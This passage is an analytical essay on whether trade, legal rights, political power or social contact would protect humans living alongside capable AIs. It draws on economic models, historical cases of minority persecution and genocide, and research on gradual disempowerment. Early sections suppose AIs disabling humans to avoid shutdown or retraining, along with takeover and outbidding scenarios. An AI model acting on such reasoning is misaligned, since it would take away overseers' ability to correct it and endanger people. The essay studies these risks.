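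Even a group that meets all of Jha's conditions is vulnerable when its neighbours stop thinking about the future. Jha suggests this may explain why Idi Amin, facing invasion from Tanzania, expelled close to 80,000 South Asians from Uganda in 1972, although the expulsion badly damaged Ugandan commerce. The economist Moritz Schularick, whose comments appear with the paper, called it "difficult reading for all trade idealists" because trade brings peace only under such restrictive conditions. He added that education and globalisation may gradually turn complementary groups into competitors.

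### Salib and Goldstein's trade with AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* applies similar reasoning to AIs that are about as capable as humans and have somewhat different goals. Its authors, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, start from the fact that the law treats an AI as its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable humans first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

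| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack and each get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had. A treaty would not help, because the loser of a war between humans and AIs would have no court left in which to sue.

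But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an hour of computer time in return for work on a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts. AIs would also need the right to own property, so they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue people who harmed them, so humans couldn't use threats to make them work. In the model, each completed contract is worth 3 to each side. A side that breaks a contract ends up with 2, because a court makes it pay damages.

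An attack yields at most 5,000 and ends all trade. Trade yields 3 per round, so it takes 1,667 rounds to bring in more than 5,000. Discounting limits the total value of trade to 3/(1 − δ), however many rounds there are. Salib and Goldstein leave it out, and think it would generally just increase the number of rounds required. The limit is above 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994 per round. With one contract a day, this is a modest requirement, since the parties need only value next year at 80% or more of this year. With one contract a year, they would have to be almost indifferent between a payment now and the same payment decades later. As in Jha's model, the result depends on how much trade there is each year compared with what an attacker could seize.

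Even with plenty of trade, war remains possible. Humans who expect AIs to attack get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because making that sacrifice would be a believable sign that humans intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument, unlike Assadi's, fails if humans have nothing to offer. Humans could sell land or computers, but this would protect them only until AIs had bought what they wanted. Long-term safety requires human work to stay valuable.

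### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Betty has a *comparative advantage* in tax returns, meaning she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on them.

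An AI can copy itself, so it will not run short of time as Alice does, but it may run short of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose main goal is finding prime numbers. It could use a chip to control a robot that maintains its servers, but it would rather use the chip to find primes and pay a human to maintain the servers. This works because humans don't need chips to live. They do need energy, so if energy were the scarce resource, an AI would do better to take all the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

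They also mention *cost disease*, the tendency of work that is hard to speed up to take a growing share of spending. Suppose people spend $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on nursing. If the price of the goods falls by 90% and people buy twice as many, they spend $10 on goods, and nursing rises from half of all spending to 83%. Salib and Goldstein note that manufacturing and agriculture shrank as a share of spending in this way during the twentieth century. But this helps human workers only until robots can nurse, when the growing share goes to whoever owns the robots.

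Comparative advantage guarantees very little about wages. Suppose that an AI can maintain ten server racks with an hour of chip time, while a person can maintain one rack in an hour. If the best other use of the chip is worth $2 an hour, the AI saves 20 cents on each rack it leaves to a human, so it will pay at most 20 cents an hour. Trade at that wage would benefit both sides in the economist's sense, but someone who needs $5 an hour for food and rent could not live on it. The most an AI will pay is

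(value of an hour of chip time) × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour of chip time).

Salib and Goldstein argue that more powerful AIs would generally gain more from trade, because their time would be worth more. The formula shows this is true only if AIs improve faster at their best work than at the work they give to humans. If the AI became twice as good at everything, an hour of chip time would be worth $4, but the AI could maintain twenty racks in that hour, so the wage limit would still be 20 cents. If chips became cheaper to make, their time would be worth less and the limit would fall.

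When Filan raised the problem of wages in *44*, a June 2025 episode of AXRP, Salib conceded that if far more people can do the available jobs than AIs need, pay is "bid down to almost zero and everybody dies". Filan also doubted that AIs would always find it worthwhile to explain a job. A cleaner in a highly optimised server room might need to be told never to touch some parts and to use a special broom on others, and an AI might find it quicker to do the sweeping itself. Salib agreed that such difficulties can prevent a trade that would otherwise benefit both sides.

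People whose work earns less than they need would have to live on savings or public support, and they would still use land and energy that AIs want. If this raises AIs' costs by more than human work saves them, g is negative and humans are in the position of Jha's rivals, which is worse than being merely dispensable.

Taxes could make up the difference. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion piece to Salib and Goldstein's article, proposes taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs own them, and redistributing the money. But Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could credibly promise AIs a right not to be shut down, partly because such a right benefits one side only at the other's expense. A tax on AIs to support people who do no work has the same weakness, so something other than trade would have to protect it.

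### When both sides can see the end coming

Trade may fail to keep the peace even before human work loses its value. Filan suggested that AIs would probably improve faster than humans, and that both sides could foresee a day when AIs would be better off taking everything. Humans would then want to strike before that day, AIs would want to strike before humans did, and so on back to the present. Salib thought people should be "medium worried" about this. He accepted that war would probably come early if everyone could predict when trade would stop being worthwhile and that date was fairly near.

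In the earlier example with a prize of 5, the stronger side does best to keep trading as long as it expects to gain at least 0.56 the next year, and to attack when it expects less. The weaker side can foresee the attack, and its chances get worse the longer it waits. Jha's merchants would leave town at that point. Humans would have nowhere to go, so they might see a first strike as their best remaining option, and the AIs would know that.

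Salib answered that the end of useful trade is hard to predict, because comparative advantage can last even after humans are no longer better at anything. Filan asked whether, in that case, researchers should avoid studying the question. Salib granted that both sides need to believe trade could continue indefinitely, but on balance he thought it better to know more, because people could then use the early years of trade to shape what followed.

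One way to do this would be to keep humans useful by law. Salib and Goldstein suggest that governments could forbid AIs to get better at tasks that humans still do more efficiently, and make obeying this a condition of AIs keeping their rights. Jha describes a similar barrier in India's medieval ports, where Hindus who went to sea lost their caste, which left overseas trade to Muslims. Schularick warned that such barriers hold back innovation and may perpetuate prejudice between the groups. AIs would also lose out by obeying a ban on learning human jobs, and would lose more as the jobs became easier for them to learn. Humans would then depend on AIs' willingness to obey the law, as they would in Assadi's account.

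## The view that protection lasts only as long as a group's power

A law that kept AIs out of human jobs would need someone to enforce it long after AIs had stopped gaining from it. On the third view, the people who run courts, parliaments and police forces protect the groups they depend on. A group that loses its economic and military power may keep its legal rights for a while, but eventually officials will stop enforcing them or legislators will repeal them.

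Power here means the ability to make others worse off by refusing to work, voting them out or fighting. Groups that do useful work often have power, but a group can have either without the other. Enslaved cotton pickers in the American South did very valuable work and had almost no protection, since their owners could force them to do it. Pensioners in a democracy do little paid work, but governments look after them because they vote. On the third view, pensioners would lose their pensions soon after losing the vote.

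### What a minority costs and what it produces

Economists have applied this reasoning even to massacres. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) model a ruling group's decision whether to kill members of a weaker group in the same country. Members of the weaker group have a claim on the country's future income, including income from oil or diamonds, but they also add to that income by working. Killing them frees their share of the income at the loss of what they would have produced.

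The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resource income is large, society is polarised, labour is unproductive, and institutions limit how unequally the rulers can divide that income. The last condition is surprising because a rule that guarantees a minority its share would seem to protect it.

A simplified version, which is not the model in the paper, shows how such a rule can be dangerous. Let R be resource income per head of the population and b the output of each person's work. The law guarantees each member of the minority a fraction L of an equal share, which comes to L(R + b). If the majority removes that person, it saves L(R + b) and loses b. When the minority is a share n of the population, the total gain per head of the original population is

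n[L(R + b) − b] = n[LR − (1 − L)b],

before the costs of fighting and killing. The table gives the part in brackets, which is the majority's gain for each person removed, when resource income is 10 per head.

| Output per person (b) | No guarantee | L = 20% | L = 50% | L = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −40 | −30 | −15 | 5 |
| 10 | −10 | −6 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

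The majority breaks even when L equals b/(R + b). If each person produces 40, the minority can safely have up to 80% of an equal share. The limit falls to 50% when output is 10, to about 9% when it is 1, and to zero when it is zero. With zero output, the majority gains LR by getting rid of the minority, so any improvement in the guarantee increases the incentive to do so.

This happens only because the majority in the example can kill the minority but can't stop paying it. A majority free to break the guarantee would keep the money and gain nothing more by killing, although the minority might then starve. A rule that reliably prevented both killing and nonpayment would be safe. The danger comes from enforcing payments without protecting lives, as foreign governments might do if they imposed a power-sharing deal and then withdrew. In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*,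 Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) warn that nobody can judge minimum standards for defeated minorities, or threats of intervention, without considering a country's economy and social divisions.

The simplified formula agrees with the paper's predictions about resources, productivity and sharing rules. It also fits the prediction about polarisation in one respect, since each member of the majority stands to gain more when the minority is larger. But the majority can also gain a lot from a small group that has a special claim to the resources, perhaps because it lives on top of them. If 2% of the population could claim 30% of the resource income in the example, each member's claim would be worth 150, fifteen times an equal share, and a group that small would be easy to overpower.

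Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on both countries and ethnic groups, and both analyses supported the role of oil, gas and diamonds. The evidence is less informative about people whose work has lost its value. Countries where labour is unproductive are poor, and poor countries tend to have weaker governments and more civil wars, so killing could be more common there even if no ruler calculated what a minority's labour was worth. The 2016 chapter also notes that mass killings typically come at the end of civil wars, so a dispensable minority that had never taken up arms might be safer than these cases suggest.

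The formula leaves out conscience, the fear of setting a precedent, and the chance that outsiders will intervene. We could add all three as a penalty c for each person killed. With output at zero and a guarantee of 50%, the minority is safe if c is more than 5. Once the minority's work is worthless, c has to come from the majority's scruples and fears, outsiders, or the minority's own ability to fight back. The minority controls only the last of these, which is why people who hold the third view care so much about it.

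### Promises from the stronger side

A group that foresees its decline might try to secure a good agreement while it is still strong. But the other side will be able to break the agreement later, and both sides know this when they sign. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon made this commitment problem one of his main explanations for why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would.

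Suppose two groups share an income of 100 a year for two years. The declining group has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the income from then on. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining group. If it waits, the rising group can avoid a war next year by offering it 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the declining group gets at least 120 this year, which is more than the 100 the two groups have to share.

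The rising group would be willing to give up the whole 100 now and promise another 40 next year, because that would leave it with 60, while a war now is worth only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to it. But next year it will have no reason to give more than 10, so the declining group fights now. If the declining group's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, it could count on 40 next year, and an offer of 90 now would prevent a war.

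In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, first strikes, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In all three, large and rapid shifts in power can lead to war. A dispute over a minority's control of its local police is an example of the third kind, because giving up that control makes every later demand harder to resist.

Fearon applied the idea to minorities in *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998). When Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, its Serb minority faced a government that was still building an army. Croatian leaders could promise to respect Serbs' rights, but that promise would be much less reliable once the government had a working army and police force. Many Serbs chose to fight at once. In the United States, the federal government signed treaties with Native American nations and then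 grew far stronger than those nations.

A slow decline is more peaceful but may end no better. In the second year of the example, the stronger side must offer 60 if the weaker side has a 70% chance of winning, 20 if it has a 30% chance, and nothing if it has a 10% chance. A group could pass through all these stages over a century without ever having a good moment to fight.

Powell also gives a different reason for war: removing a threat can cost less than deterring it. Suppose guarding against a hostile group costs 5 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, guarding against it indefinitely costs the equivalent of 100 today, so a war with an expected cost of 60 would seem to save money. The expected cost of war falls as the group weakens. But a harmless group needs no guarding, so by this reasoning the group is in most danger when it is weak enough to defeat but still strong enough to be a threat.

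### Wealth without a function

The arguments so far assume that the powerful act from calculation, but Alexis de Tocqueville examined hatred. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he asked why French peasants hated the remains of feudalism more than German peasants did, even though many Germans were still serfs and many of the French owned land. He answered that royal officials had taken over governing the French countryside. Nobles no longer kept order or looked after the poor, but they still collected dues and escaped some of the heaviest taxes. Peasants had put up with the nobles while they governed, but saw no reason to keep paying them once they stopped.

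Hannah Arendt used this account to explain modern antisemitism in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Jewish financiers had lent to European rulers since the seventeenth century, and governments had protected them in return. She argued that by the late nineteenth century states no longer depended on these financiers, yet many Jewish families were still rich. She thought people will tolerate even an oppressor who has some visible function, but see no reason to tolerate wealth without function or power. In her account, antisemitism reached its height after Jews had lost their public role and influence.

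If Arendt is right, the formula above leaves out the danger that resentment poses to a group of rentiers. People who resent the rich may attack them even with nothing to gain, and the more comfortably the rentiers live, the more people resent them.

Historians have disputed both halves of the comparison. Guy Chaussinand-Nogaret argued in *The French Nobility in the Eighteenth Century* (1976) that many nobles were active entrepreneurs who invested in mines, ironworks and overseas trade. This is stronger evidence against the general idea of a functionless class than against Tocqueville, whose complaint was about local government.

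David Nirenberg makes a more fundamental criticism of Arendt in *Anti-Judaism* (2013). He objects to explaining hatred of Jews by what Jews actually did in the economy, because Europeans had learned over many centuries to interpret the world through hostile ideas about Judaism, even where hardly any Jews lived. The victims of the Holocaust also fit Arendt's theory badly, since most lived in Poland and the Soviet Union and very few were rich. Her argument may help explain the appeal of propaganda about Jewish bankers, but it can't explain why the killers targeted poor Jews too.

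The hatred that Tocqueville described also had limited effects at first. In August 1789 the National Assembly abolished the nobles' feudal privileges but left them their land. Many nobles later lost land or their lives, after some had emigrated and France had gone to war with foreign monarchs.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Writers on AI have extended the third view from minorities to humanity as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and governments and companies have had to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content because they could not run without human workers. The paper says the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society that could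 run without human workers.

They look at three ways in which states depend on their citizens:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on taxes from human work gains when its people are healthy and skilled. If AI companies' profits supply most of the revenue, it gains much less from paying for schools.
- **Force.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove this check, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts.
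- **Law.** Human officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply rules. If AIs draft and interpret the law, it may become too complicated for people to use without an AI's help.

All of this could happen without an AI disobeying or seizing anything. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people are richer than today but have little influence over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

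Absolute disempowerment is a problem for Assadi's argument, because it can happen while everyone respects property rights. Suppose a retired person's income grows by 2% a year while the prices of land and energy rise by 5%. After fifty years, the income buys less than a quarter as much land or energy as it once did. Someone who owned land would be fine, since its value would rise too, but someone who rented a flat and lived on a fixed share of tax revenue might not be.

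Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the basic income that Patel proposes. A government that depends on taxpayers has to listen to them. If people depend on the government for their income instead, it gains economic leverage over them, and they have to trust it more just as its reasons to care about them weaken.

Oil states offer some evidence on how rulers behave when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Many countries rich in oil or minerals have done badly by their citizens, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people bring in revenue or can threaten the organisations' hold on power. They expect income from AI to have the same kind of effect as income from oil, but stronger. Oil runs out, and oil states still need some human workers and soldiers,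 whereas AI and robots could eventually replace nearly all of them.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries began to rely on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, their governments would need a skilled population much less.

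However, oil states have treated their citizens very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades took power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

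Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a Marxist rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and he spent money on ordinary people to win them over. This supports the third view rather well, because Omanis got hospitals when they could endanger the regime. It also suggests that humans would fare worse under a government whose machines could put down any rebellion.

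Norway is harder to explain by threats. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. The country had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Defenders of shared law can therefore point to Norway as a place where good institutions survived even though the state came to need its citizens' taxes much less. But Norwegians still staffed the army and the civil service, and they could vote out a government that stole the fund, so Norway does not show whether its institutions would have survived the loss of those powers as well.

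### Owning the capital

One common reply is that humans won't need to work because they will own the AI companies. Some writers on AI answer by comparing these owners to Europe's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital, then mainly land, and dominated politics. Within one or two centuries aristocrats were a minor force, even in countries where nobody confiscated their estates.

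On this account, aristocrats lost their position because the new wealth came from factories and railways, many of them built by newcomers. Landowners knew what a field would earn as a farm but had little idea what it would earn as a factory site, and they competed with each other for tenants, so they got ordinary rents and industrialists kept most of the profit. Owning shares in the new companies would have helped, but shareholders usually know far less about a business than its managers do, and human shareholders would know even less about companies that AIs ran at high speed.

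Even a small leak of this kind compounds. If the original owners lose a fraction ℓ of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they keep (1 − ℓ)ᵗ of their original share after t rounds. A 1% leak halves their share in 69 rounds, and a 10% leak halves it in seven.

The owners may still get much richer even as they lose relative power. If the economy doubles in each round and they lose 10% of their share each time, after ten rounds they have about 35% of an economy 1,024 times as large, which makes them about 357 times as wealthy as when they began.

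Spending reduces a group's share of wealth just as a leak does. If humans and AIs both earn 10% a year on their investments, but humans spend 4 percentage points of that on living while AIs reinvest everything, the human share of all wealth falls from 90% to 50% in about 59 years, even without theft or bad investments.

On the third view, humans become less safe as their share shrinks, because they have less money to hire guards, lobby politicians or resist in court. The calculation based on Assadi's argument gave the opposite result.

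The aristocratic comparison also has weaknesses. Many descendants of British nobles are still very rich, although Europe's landowning classes were much larger than the surviving British peerage, and their heirs are harder to trace. More importantly, landowners had to deal with people who wanted fortunes of their own. If human owners had capable AIs that wanted nothing for themselves, those AIs could find the best new investments and watch the managers for them, which would prevent much of the loss of wealth. The argument is strongest where AIs can own property, as Assadi, Salib and Goldstein all propose, because the property rights that give AIs a reason to keep the peace also let them accumulate the wealth that humans lose.

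### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change makes the next one easier, as when companies grow rich from AI and use the money to influence politics. Jedlička objects that they allow for no feedback in the other direction, such as protest movements or organised opposition that slows adoption. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", which he finds implausible given how often conflict has changed the course of history.

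People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. Jedlička thinks expectations of very powerful AI could have similarly large effects before such AI exists, and he calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity". Countries might then take different paths, and some might reverse course.

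The objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to get harder as companies gain influence and governments get better at surveillance. But much of what they describe would happen after AI had replaced many officials and soldiers. They say less about the earlier years, when a strike by tax collectors or an army's refusal to obey could still stop a government. Expecting a decline could also set off the early war that Filan described.

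Timing is therefore the main difficulty with relying on resistance. People would have to act while governments still needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, but in the relative version of disempowerment most of them would be getting richer during those years.

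## Does living side by side prevent violence?

Hanson hoped that direct social ties would help protect humans from ems. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a theory about such ties, the *contact hypothesis*, in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He argued that getting to know members of another group reduces prejudice if people meet as equals, share a goal, have to cooperate, and have the support of the authorities. A minority that lives among the majority has many more chances for such meetings than one that lives apart.

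Even if Allport was right, contact protects a minority from violence only under two further conditions. People who like a few members of the group have to extend that goodwill to the rest, and they have to act on it when a crowd gathers or a government gives orders. Researchers can test the first condition with experiments, but the second only with historical evidence.

### From teammates to strangers

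Surveys of mixed neighbourhoods are hard to interpret because tolerant people seek out mixed company. Researchers therefore assign people to mixed or unmixed groups at random and measure their prejudice later. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed 27 such trials in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019). On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move a person of median tolerance to about the 65th percentile.

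The review also gave reasons for caution. Its abstract, quoted in Gelman's *The Other Side of the Night* (2017), reports substantially weaker effects on ethnic and racial prejudice. In the three trials with analysis plans published in advance, the average effect was only 0.016, or practically zero. Without such a plan, researchers can choose which results to emphasise, and may never write up a trial that found no effect.

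Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, dealt with this problem by searching public registries for trials whose researchers had declared their main outcomes beforehand. He found results for 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. He expected about a quarter of future programmes to make relations worse.

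A trial in Iraq suggests that playing on mixed teams can build goodwill beyond teammates, but that this goodwill may not extend beyond soccer. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa 2020) studied Christians whom Islamic State had driven from their homes. J-PAL's *Improving tolerance through soccer* reports that research staff recruited 42 Christian teams for a two-month league. Mousa randomly assigned players to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than those from all-Christian teams. They were also more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award. But Mousa found no clear effect on whether they ate at a restaurant in Muslim-dominated Mosul, went to a mixed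 social event or gave money to a mixed charity.

Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can social contact reduce prejudice*, studied 849 young men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city where Christians and Muslims had repeatedly killed one another. They gave some of the men sixteen weeks of computer training in mixed classes, gave others the same training in classes of their own religion, and gave the rest no training. The mixed classes didn't change the men's prejudices. Men from mixed classes did discriminate less than men from single-religion classes, but mainly because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more, an effect that mixing seems to have prevented.

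Lowe found the same limit in the few trials that measured both kinds of outcome. Effects on how people treated the other group as a whole were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people they had met.

These programmes involved a median of only one hour of contact. A lifetime on the same street might do more, but the longest trials are not encouraging. *Rearranging the Desk Chairs* randomized seating plans in Hungarian schools, so that more than 2,000 pupils spent several hundred hours beside their assigned neighbours. It found no detectable effect on discrimination or on friendships between ethnic groups. Norwegian recruits who shared a room with ethnic minority soldiers for eight weeks thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to say that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

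A minority's safety depends mostly on how the majority behaves, and majorities sometimes react badly even to friendly contact. Lowe describes a trial in which Lebanese and Syrian youths became less prejudiced after twelve weeks in mixed classes, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The Lebanese, the dominant group, accounted for the drop.

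In a trial at a West Bengal factory, Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Working with Muslims tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims only in jobs that required continuous coordination, even though mixed teams got less done in those jobs. This suggests that contact works best between people who depend on one another. If so, an economically dispensable group would benefit less from it.

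### Segregation and lynching in the American South

These trials measured attitudes, friendships and small choices. For violence, we have to compare places that were already more or less mixed. *Racial Segregation and Southern Lynching* (Cook, Logan and Parman, 2018) uses the complete 1880 census to identify households with next-door neighbours of another race. Its segregation index compares the number of these households in a county with the numbers expected under random settlement and under complete segregation. For example, if random settlement would give a county 200 such households, complete segregation would give it 10, and the census shows 105, the county scores (200 − 105) / (200 − 10) = 0.5.

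They then counted lynchings between 1882 and 1930 in about 780 counties across ten states. Among counties in the same state with similar shares of Black residents, a county one standard deviation more segregated had about one more lynching over the period. This is a large difference, since their state totals imply an average of about 3.5 lynchings per county.

Cook and colleagues also separated the 2,462 Black victims from the 289 white ones. Segregation was strongly associated with the lynching of Black people but not with the lynching of white people, so segregated counties were not just more violent in general. Having next-door neighbours of another race seems to have mattered more than living in the same district as them, because older indices based on district boundaries showed no relationship with lynching.

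The lynchings in these data can't have caused the segregation, which the census recorded first. But whites in some counties may have been more hostile from the start, and that hostility may have led them both to keep Black families at a distance and later to join mobs. Black residents' economic usefulness could also explain part of the pattern, since a white farmer would lose a worker if a mob killed a Black neighbour who worked his land.

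Even if mixing did save people from mobs because white neighbours stood up for them, it didn't protect their rights. The less segregated counties were in the same states that took the vote from Black citizens and passed the Jim Crow segregation laws.

### Rwanda

Hutu and Tutsi lived side by side in most of Rwanda, and most people in both groups farmed. After assassins killed the Hutu president on 6 April 1994, Hutu extremists took control of the government and used it to organise the extermination of the Tutsi minority. In just over a hundred days, soldiers, militiamen and ordinary civilians killed between 507,000 and 850,000 Tutsi.

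McDoom (2012), in *Predicting Violence within Genocides*, asked why the killing started immediately in some of the country's 145 communes and only after two weeks in others. To measure integration, he took the Hutu share of the population in each sector, a subdivision of a commune, and averaged it over the commune's Tutsi:

Σ (xᵢ / X)(yᵢ / tᵢ),

where xᵢ, yᵢ and tᵢ are the numbers of Tutsi, Hutu and all residents in sector i, and X is the number of Tutsi in the commune. The average commune scored 86.6%, and scores ranged from 10.5% to 100%. He then estimated how each feature of a commune changed the odds that killing would begin there in a given three-day period, if it had not begun already.

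| Feature of the commune | Change in the odds of killing beginning |
|---|---|
| One percentage point more integrated | −5% |
| Mayor from an opposition party | −54% |
| Each neighbouring commune already violent | +71% |
| Outside government control | −94% |

A commune that scored ten points higher on integration therefore had odds about 40% lower in each period. But no commune under government control escaped the killing, however well Hutu and Tutsi had got on. The nine communes that did escape were all in rebel hands or in a demilitarised zone when the president died.

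Taba, in the centre of the country, held out for almost two weeks. Its mayor, Jean-Paul Akayesu, belonged to an opposition party. He sheltered Tutsi refugees at his offices, had police guard them, and organised patrols of Hutu and Tutsi that kept attackers out. A river also protected the commune's northern border. On 18 April the extremist prime minister summoned the region's mayors to a meeting, where party leaders threatened them. Akayesu changed sides the next day and told residents to hunt down the rebels' "accomplices", which they understood to mean Tutsi. Militiamen and soldiers, helped by residents, then killed Taba's Tutsi over two days.

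In Mukingo, in northern Rwanda, the killing began the morning after the president's death. The local party leader, Juvénal Kajilijeli, had already trained a militia, and took his orders by telephone from the ruling party's national secretary.

McDoom's own index doesn't clearly support his description of Taba as the well-integrated commune and Mukingo as the divided one. Taba's score can't have been above 92%, because Tutsi were just over 8% of its population. Mukingo, where Tutsi were only 1.3%, would score almost 99% if they lived evenly spread across the commune. A high score can therefore mean that there were very few Tutsi, and a small number of families may have had few Hutu friends to stand up for them. When McDoom used a different index, which measured how evenly Tutsi were spread within each commune, he found no relationship with the timing of violence. The evidence that control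 by extremists hastened the killing is therefore stronger than the evidence that integration delayed it.

A second study, *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, found more killing in communes near the centre of extremist power and in those that seemed less cohesive, based on a comparison of 142 communes. This suggests that strong local ties may have saved some lives as well as delaying the killing. But there was also more killing where state agents met strong opposition. Communes that resisted may have delayed the killing and then faced a heavier attack.

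McDoom's *Predicting violence within genocide* (2014), the published version of his study, argued that weak extremist control could delay or avert violence, but claimed only that integration could delay it. A delay helps if rescuers are coming, but the rebels took over three months to capture the whole country, and Akayesu did not flee Taba until late June. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's commentary on this research, which has the same title, concluded that peacekeepers might do more good if they went quickly to places where the risk was still low. It added that the pattern needs testing outside Rwanda.

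Close ties among neighbours also helped to recruit killers in the Rwandan genocide. McDoom's *Antisocial capital* (2014) found that men who took part had larger social networks than those who didn't, and more connections to other perpetrators. Ties of kinship and neighbourhood were especially influential. In an interview for LSE's *Social networks and close quarters* (2021), McDoom said that people living within 300 metres of a killer were more likely to join in, while those who lived alone at the top of a hill were far less likely to. He estimated that one in four Hutu men organised or committed at least one act of violence.

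These were mostly ties among Hutu, so they don't show that friendship with Tutsi was useless. In other work, McDoom found that neighbours and relatives encouraged people to take part but also discouraged them. But people in a close-knit village find it hard to refuse what everyone around them is doing, whether that is protecting a minority or attacking it.

### Intermarriage in Yugoslavia

Mixed marriage is a much closer tie than sharing a street, and it seemed common in Yugoslavia. In 1990, according to the news agency IPS, 13% of married people there had a spouse from another ethnic group. In 1991 the figure was 27% in Croatia, where most mixed marriages were between Croats and Serbs, and 17% in Bosnia. A former head of the statistics office told IPS that it was hard to find anyone without a relative in a mixed marriage. War still began in both republics within a year or so.

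In *Where East Meets West*, Botev argued that people had exaggerated how common mixed marriages were. Using marriage registrations from 1962 to 1989, he found no clear increase. Bosnia's 17% rate of mixed marriage does look small. Its population in 1991 was about 44% Muslim, 31% Serb and 17% Croat, so random pairing would have made about two-thirds of marriages mixed. On this reading, Yugoslavia was never integrated enough to test whether integration prevents war.

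In a letter replying to Botev's work, Gagnon argued that the relevant measure is how common intermarriage was in the places where people fought, not the national average. IPS reported that 30% of newlyweds in central Sarajevo and in Mostar married outside their group, the highest rates in the country. Bosnian Serb forces besieged Sarajevo for almost four years, and Croat and Bosniak forces later fought over Mostar street by street.

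Gagnon developed this point in *The Myth of Ethnic War* (2004), arguing that political leaders brought violence into mixed communities from outside. Surveys from shortly before the war fit his account. Hodson, Sekulić and Massey reported in *National Tolerance in the Former Yugoslavia* (1994) that Bosnia, the most mixed republic, was also the most tolerant. Bosnia later had the deadliest war. Stefano Costalli and Francesco Moro found in *Ethnicity and Strategy in the Bosnian Civil War* (2012) that violence was more severe in ethnically polarised municipalities. An army that wants a territory with only one ethnic group has the most people to kill or drive out where groups are most mixed.

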